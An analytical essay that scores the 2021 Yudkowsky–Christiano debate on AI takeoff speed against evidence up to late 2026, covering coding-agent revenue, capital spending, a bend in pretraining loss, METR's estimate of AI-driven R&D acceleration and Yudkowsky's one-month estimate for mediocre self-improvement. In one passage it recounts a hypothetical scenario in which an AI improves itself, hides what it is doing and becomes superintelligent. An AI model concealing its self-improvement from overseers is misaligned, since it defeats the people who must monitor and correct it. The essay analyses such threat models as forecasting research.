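The participant argued that a chess program far below human level gets its results from whatever it does best, such as spotting short tactics. Near the top, its results depend on whatever it does worst, so its progress seems to slow just as it reaches the level of good human players. It follows that AIs built very differently from people should spend a long time in the human range, and that a fast takeoff is more likely with an AI whose strengths and weaknesses resemble ours. Yudkowsky could answer that chess programs are narrow and don't improve themselves, but language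 models have been uneven in the same way.

#### Not yet the kind of AI on the chart

Ruthenis also argued that if language models are not real AGI, their slow progress shows little about how fast real AGI would go from dull to brilliant. He still expected something much like the chart once real AGI arrived. Others had said similar things in 2023. One wrote that GPT-4 was far below the village idiot at most of what a village idiot uses a brain for, much as a Go program is. The same person joked that people might soon be describing an AI as far below the village idiot at most things and "merely better than humans at terraforming the solar system".

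The defence implies that real AGI will cross the human range quickly, but nobody in the discussion gave a test for when real AGI has arrived. Without one, as the joke suggests, any AI that crosses slowly can be declared the wrong kind. Yudkowsky had drawn a similar line when he discussed GPT-3 in 2021, so the distinction is older than the evidence. Using it to excuse the chart is still ad hoc until someone names an ability that would show real AGI has arrived and says how soon afterwards it should finish crossing the human range.

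A model's blunders on easy tasks don't settle which kind of AI it is. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking all minds on a single line, and holds that such errors do not by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. An excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't establish broad ability either. It is therefore hard to exclude a language model from Yudkowsky's chart, and just as hard to place it there. Yudkowsky himself put GPT-4o or o1 at the village idiot's level, if only "arguably", so he can't easily say that the chart was never about models like these.

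## 2025 and 2026: the takeoff forecasts against events so far

In August 2025, during the discussion of Yudkowsky's village idiot chart, one participant reread part of Yudkowsky's September 2021 argument with Christiano and quickly judged that Christiano looked "mildly better", because he had predicted more revenue, investment and practical effects before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability. Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia, having written in the log that "nvidia can't maintain that markup". The participant credited Yudkowsky with the Olympiad bet but found him hard to score otherwise, because he had mostly avoided confident predictions. Much more evidence has appeared since then, and some of it is less favorable to Christiano.

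### Coding assistants

Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants, and so on". He thought Codex was not yet useful in 2021 but expected its successors to speed up programming considerably before the end. Yudkowsky committed himself a little here, expecting "various jumps in its capability over the years" and some outside imitators.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months in the original estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and about every three and a half months among newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added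 much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Usefulness seems to have risen less evenly. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that the models of the previous November were only incrementally better, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now handle many harder coding problems. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly too, so this is mild evidence against his forecast. It fits Yudkowsky's argument that a small technical change can have a large effect, though he didn't predict this case.

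Christiano's forecast for Codex did worse. He guessed that its income would double every year from under $10 million, which comes to less than $160 million by 2025. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached sales of $1 billion a year within six months of its public release. The forecast was about a different company's product, but Christiano had also said that big jumps in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky had considered betting against the forecast, and he would have had a good case that he won.

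### World output

Adam Scholl, who had questioned the retraction of the chart, also questioned whether anyone could score the takeoff debate yet. He saw no sign of the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires, or of any effect of AI on output, so he thought takeoff in this sense had not started.

Another participant replied that takeoff had started, under conditions nobody had modelled. The participant said existing programs were not AGI but already made programmers and mathematicians more productive. Scholl answered that Christiano had expected very powerful AI to transform the world before incredibly powerful AI emerged. Scholl argued that if takeoff was under way while the economy still looked so ordinary, Christiano would call it fast.

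The growth figures still support Scholl. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.2% for that year and forecast 3.1% for 2026. Four years of 3% growth would raise output by about 13%, far short of a doubling. This matches Yudkowsky's prediction that growth would stay ordinary until the end. It is also compatible with Christiano's view so far, since he expected the acceleration to come later.

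If overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived soon, that would be hard to reconcile with Christiano's view. Suppose it arrives at the end of 2028. A four-year doubling of output that finished by then would have had to begin at the end of 2024, and output has grown only about 3% a year since. To complete the doubling, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years. Short timelines therefore make Christiano's definition of slow takeoff hard to meet, even if AI ability rises as smoothly as he expected.

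### Revenue and spending

They had discussed scoring Codex by whether its income followed a smooth exponential, which would favour Christiano, or looked "jumpier", which would favour Yudkowsky. OpenAI's total revenue showed both patterns, with an enormous jump in the year after ChatGPT appeared and then fast, more regular growth. Press reports collected by the blogger suisuss in *OpenAI Is Losing & Will Continue to Lose* put it at about $28 million in 2022, $1.6 billion in 2023, $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.1 billion in 2025. These figures come largely from leaks, but even a large error would not change the overall pattern.

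Christiano also predicted that once AI's output in a field was comparable to people's, AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become "twice as impactful". OpenAI's revenue doubled about every six and a half months between 2024 and 2025. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, which is a doubling every three and a third months. At its latest quarterly growth rate, 47%, revenue would double in about five and a half months.

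These rates are roughly two to four times as fast as Christiano's, but each doubling took months rather than weeks. The rates probably overstate the pace for AI as a whole, because a company can grow at its rivals' expense. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's growth might slow to the field's rate once it caught up with OpenAI.

Christiano's clearest success is on investment. In 2021 he put spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion a year and guessed that it would reach something like trillions, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to as much as $740 billion of capital spending that year, compared with about $410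 billion in 2025. Most of this pays for data centres rather than research, and AI revenues are nowhere near trillions, but spending has moved a long way towards the level Yudkowsky thought his model ruled out.

Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of that will be spent on serving customers, but even a tenth of it would exceed the $50 billion for a single AGI project that Yudkowsky had named as a sign that the world was developing as Christiano expected.

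Yudkowsky thought a large AI industry was possible without AGI. Christiano asked whether it would surprise him if AI was "a pretty big deal" in ten years without any "crazy AGI", and he answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". He imagined that people would have built useful things wherever they could collect huge amounts of data. The spending is therefore only weak evidence against his view.

### A bend in the learning curve

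Language models first learn to predict text, and further training then teaches them to reason at length and follow instructions. Researchers call a model's average error in the first stage its pretraining loss. In the 2021 log, Christiano asked whether graphs of this loss would look distinctive as AI approached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether transformers had made such graphs jump. Christiano thought they had not, and neither man made a forecast.

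On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's measurements of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* analysed them for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Ajeya Cotra also took part in the 2021 conversations. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

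Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the bend and about 14% a year after it.

That looks like the sort of break Yudkowsky expected somewhere, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalled that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. One of its leaders had described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI fixed an old problem and then used the ideas and chips it had accumulated in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape might be an artifact of the measurement, though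 he doubts it himself.

Christiano had told Yudkowsky that sudden gains would "happen all the time for individual AI projects" but not for the best systems in the field. The bend is evidence against his claim only if those systems also improved abruptly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve on 4 December, but losses are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides up text.

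Loss also misses a large part of progress because it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, so a graph of loss would not have shown the gain from reasoning models. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". He was right, and neither his own view nor Christiano's had predicted this.

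### How far AI speeds up AI research

In Christiano's account, takeoff reaches a midpoint when AI makes people and AI together "2x as good at further AI progress". He imagined the pace might double again after six more months, and again after another three. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program would count if it helped design a chip that let people write research papers twice as fast. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast, after allowing for every bottleneck.

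METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to testing this at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused just over half of it, AI alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast.

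Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025, and each company sped up once.

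Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

#### Better experiments, few new ideas

Two studies from October 2026 looked at the research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions on eight tasks, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt at each task set the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

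The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. Models had become much quicker at reaching a given result, but their final scores, the best results they could reach, kept doubling every 14.6 months.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested models on a harder task, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. METR's November update found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

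Christiano expected this stage, in which AI takes over AI research bit by bit. Yudkowsky had said, tentatively, that AI doing *all* of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. AI doing some of it doesn't contradict him, but nothing he says in the log would have led a reader to expect a long period of partial automation. The shortening doubling times are consistent with both views, since anyone who expects a FOOM should expect similar shortening just before it.

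### Yudkowsky's month

Nobody in 2021 defined the stage of "mediocre" self-improvement that Yudkowsky estimated would last about a month, so the table uses four possible starting points, from the most generous to the strictest.

| When AI became mediocre at improving AI | Date | Months to December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's AlphaEvolve shortened the training of its parent model, Gemini, by about 1% | May 2025 | 19 |
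| Progress at Anthropic began to speed up | October 2025 | 14 |
| The faster trend in TasteVal began | December 2025 | 12 |
| Anthropic released the model that beat TasteVal's experts | September 2026 | 3 |

Every interval has already lasted more than a month, and none has ended, because no AI is yet great at self-improvement in the sense they were discussing. The estimate was wrong on any ordinary reading of its wording.

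Yudkowsky could answer that these systems don't count as "mediocre at self-improvement" because they help people improve AI rather than doing it alone. Similarly, a nuclear pile that needs a constant supply of neutrons from outside is still below the critical threshold, however strong the reaction. On this reading, the phrase means an AI that could keep the process going alone, if slowly. The 2021 log doesn't make clear whether he meant this, but his question about the chip-designing program shows that he already doubted whether this kind of help was what mattered.

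Another passage from the same day complicates the answer. Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which DeepMind was using a precursor internally on a dozen experiments, "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs". The next generation then improved itself, hid what it was doing and became superintelligent. He warned readers not to treat the sketch as his whole view, but in it the stage when AI helps to build other AIs lasts only one generation. Anthropic and OpenAI have by now gone through several generations of models that help to build their successors.

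If Yudkowsky simply excluded those models, the revision would be ad hoc. It would be a refinement if he named something an AI must do alone, such as planning and running a whole cycle of research, and still expected AI to go from doing it to being great at it in only a month. Cotra recalled that he had allowed up to a couple of years for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI. That wider range is easier to reconcile with events, but only because it rules out much less.

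### Christiano's uncrowded fields

Christiano said that big advances from uncrowded fields would challenge his view. No clear case has appeared in five years, though a few cases come close.

Weather forecasting is the best candidate. In early 2022 a single researcher, Ryan Keisler, published a neural network that could forecast global weather about as well as some conventional systems. By late 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast had beaten Europe's leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures in its test, and in February 2025 Europe's forecasting centre began regularly using its own AI model. Few people had worked on machine learning for global forecasts before 2022, and the results are valuable. But the market is much smaller than the one for language models. Christiano would have been most surprised if weather forecasting had supplied a missing ingredient for general AI, and it hasn't.

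Image generators changed illustration within months of their release in 2022. One of them, Stable Diffusion, came out of a university group's idea for making image generators cheaper to run. OpenAI had shown DALL·E 2 four months before Stable Diffusion's release, and Google had shown a similar system, so the university group was one of several working on the technology.

Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, began in an open contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible. The Chinese company Moonshot reported that Muon roughly halved the computation needed to train a larger model, and used a version of it for Kimi K2. Muon is an important idea from a small part of the field, but a twofold saving is the ordinary progress Christiano expects, and many people were already working on training methods.

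Reasoning models had the largest effect. They were based on the simple idea of rewarding correct answers, and one company had it working first. But several research groups had published related ideas, far more people were working on language models in 2024 than in 2021, and DeepSeek caught up with the first such model in four months.

Christiano's view has therefore survived the test he proposed, though weather counts slightly against it. The test was easier to survive than it sounds, because he and Yudkowsky never put numbers on "big" or "crowded", and because fewer uncrowded fields are left to produce a counterexample as investment in AI grows.

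### Where the two views still part

The day after the first conversation, Yudkowsky wrote that AGI might come from outside the popular lines of research. He compared this to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which took a tiny share of the money spent on vehicles. He thought it a bit less likely that AGI would arrive "squarely in the central direction of the gold rush". So far, the popular research has produced nearly all the progress. The first AI to do research without people would considerably strengthen Christiano's view if it were simply the next version of a best-selling language model, and would strengthen Yudkowsky's if it came from a small project with a different design.

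The pace of research should also help distinguish Christiano's forecast from Yudkowsky's before the takeoff ends. If METR's estimate of a twofold speedup is right and Christiano's illustration holds, the pace should double again by about the spring of 2027 and once more by late summer. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy suggests a sharper change once AI no longer needs people, with gains that had taken months taking days or hours. An abrupt stall at that point would count against both forecasts.

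Economic growth could also distinguish the two forecasts, but only slowly. A year of 10% world growth, clearly caused by AI, would favour Christiano's. He thought such a year very likely before the end, though perhaps too late to serve as a warning.
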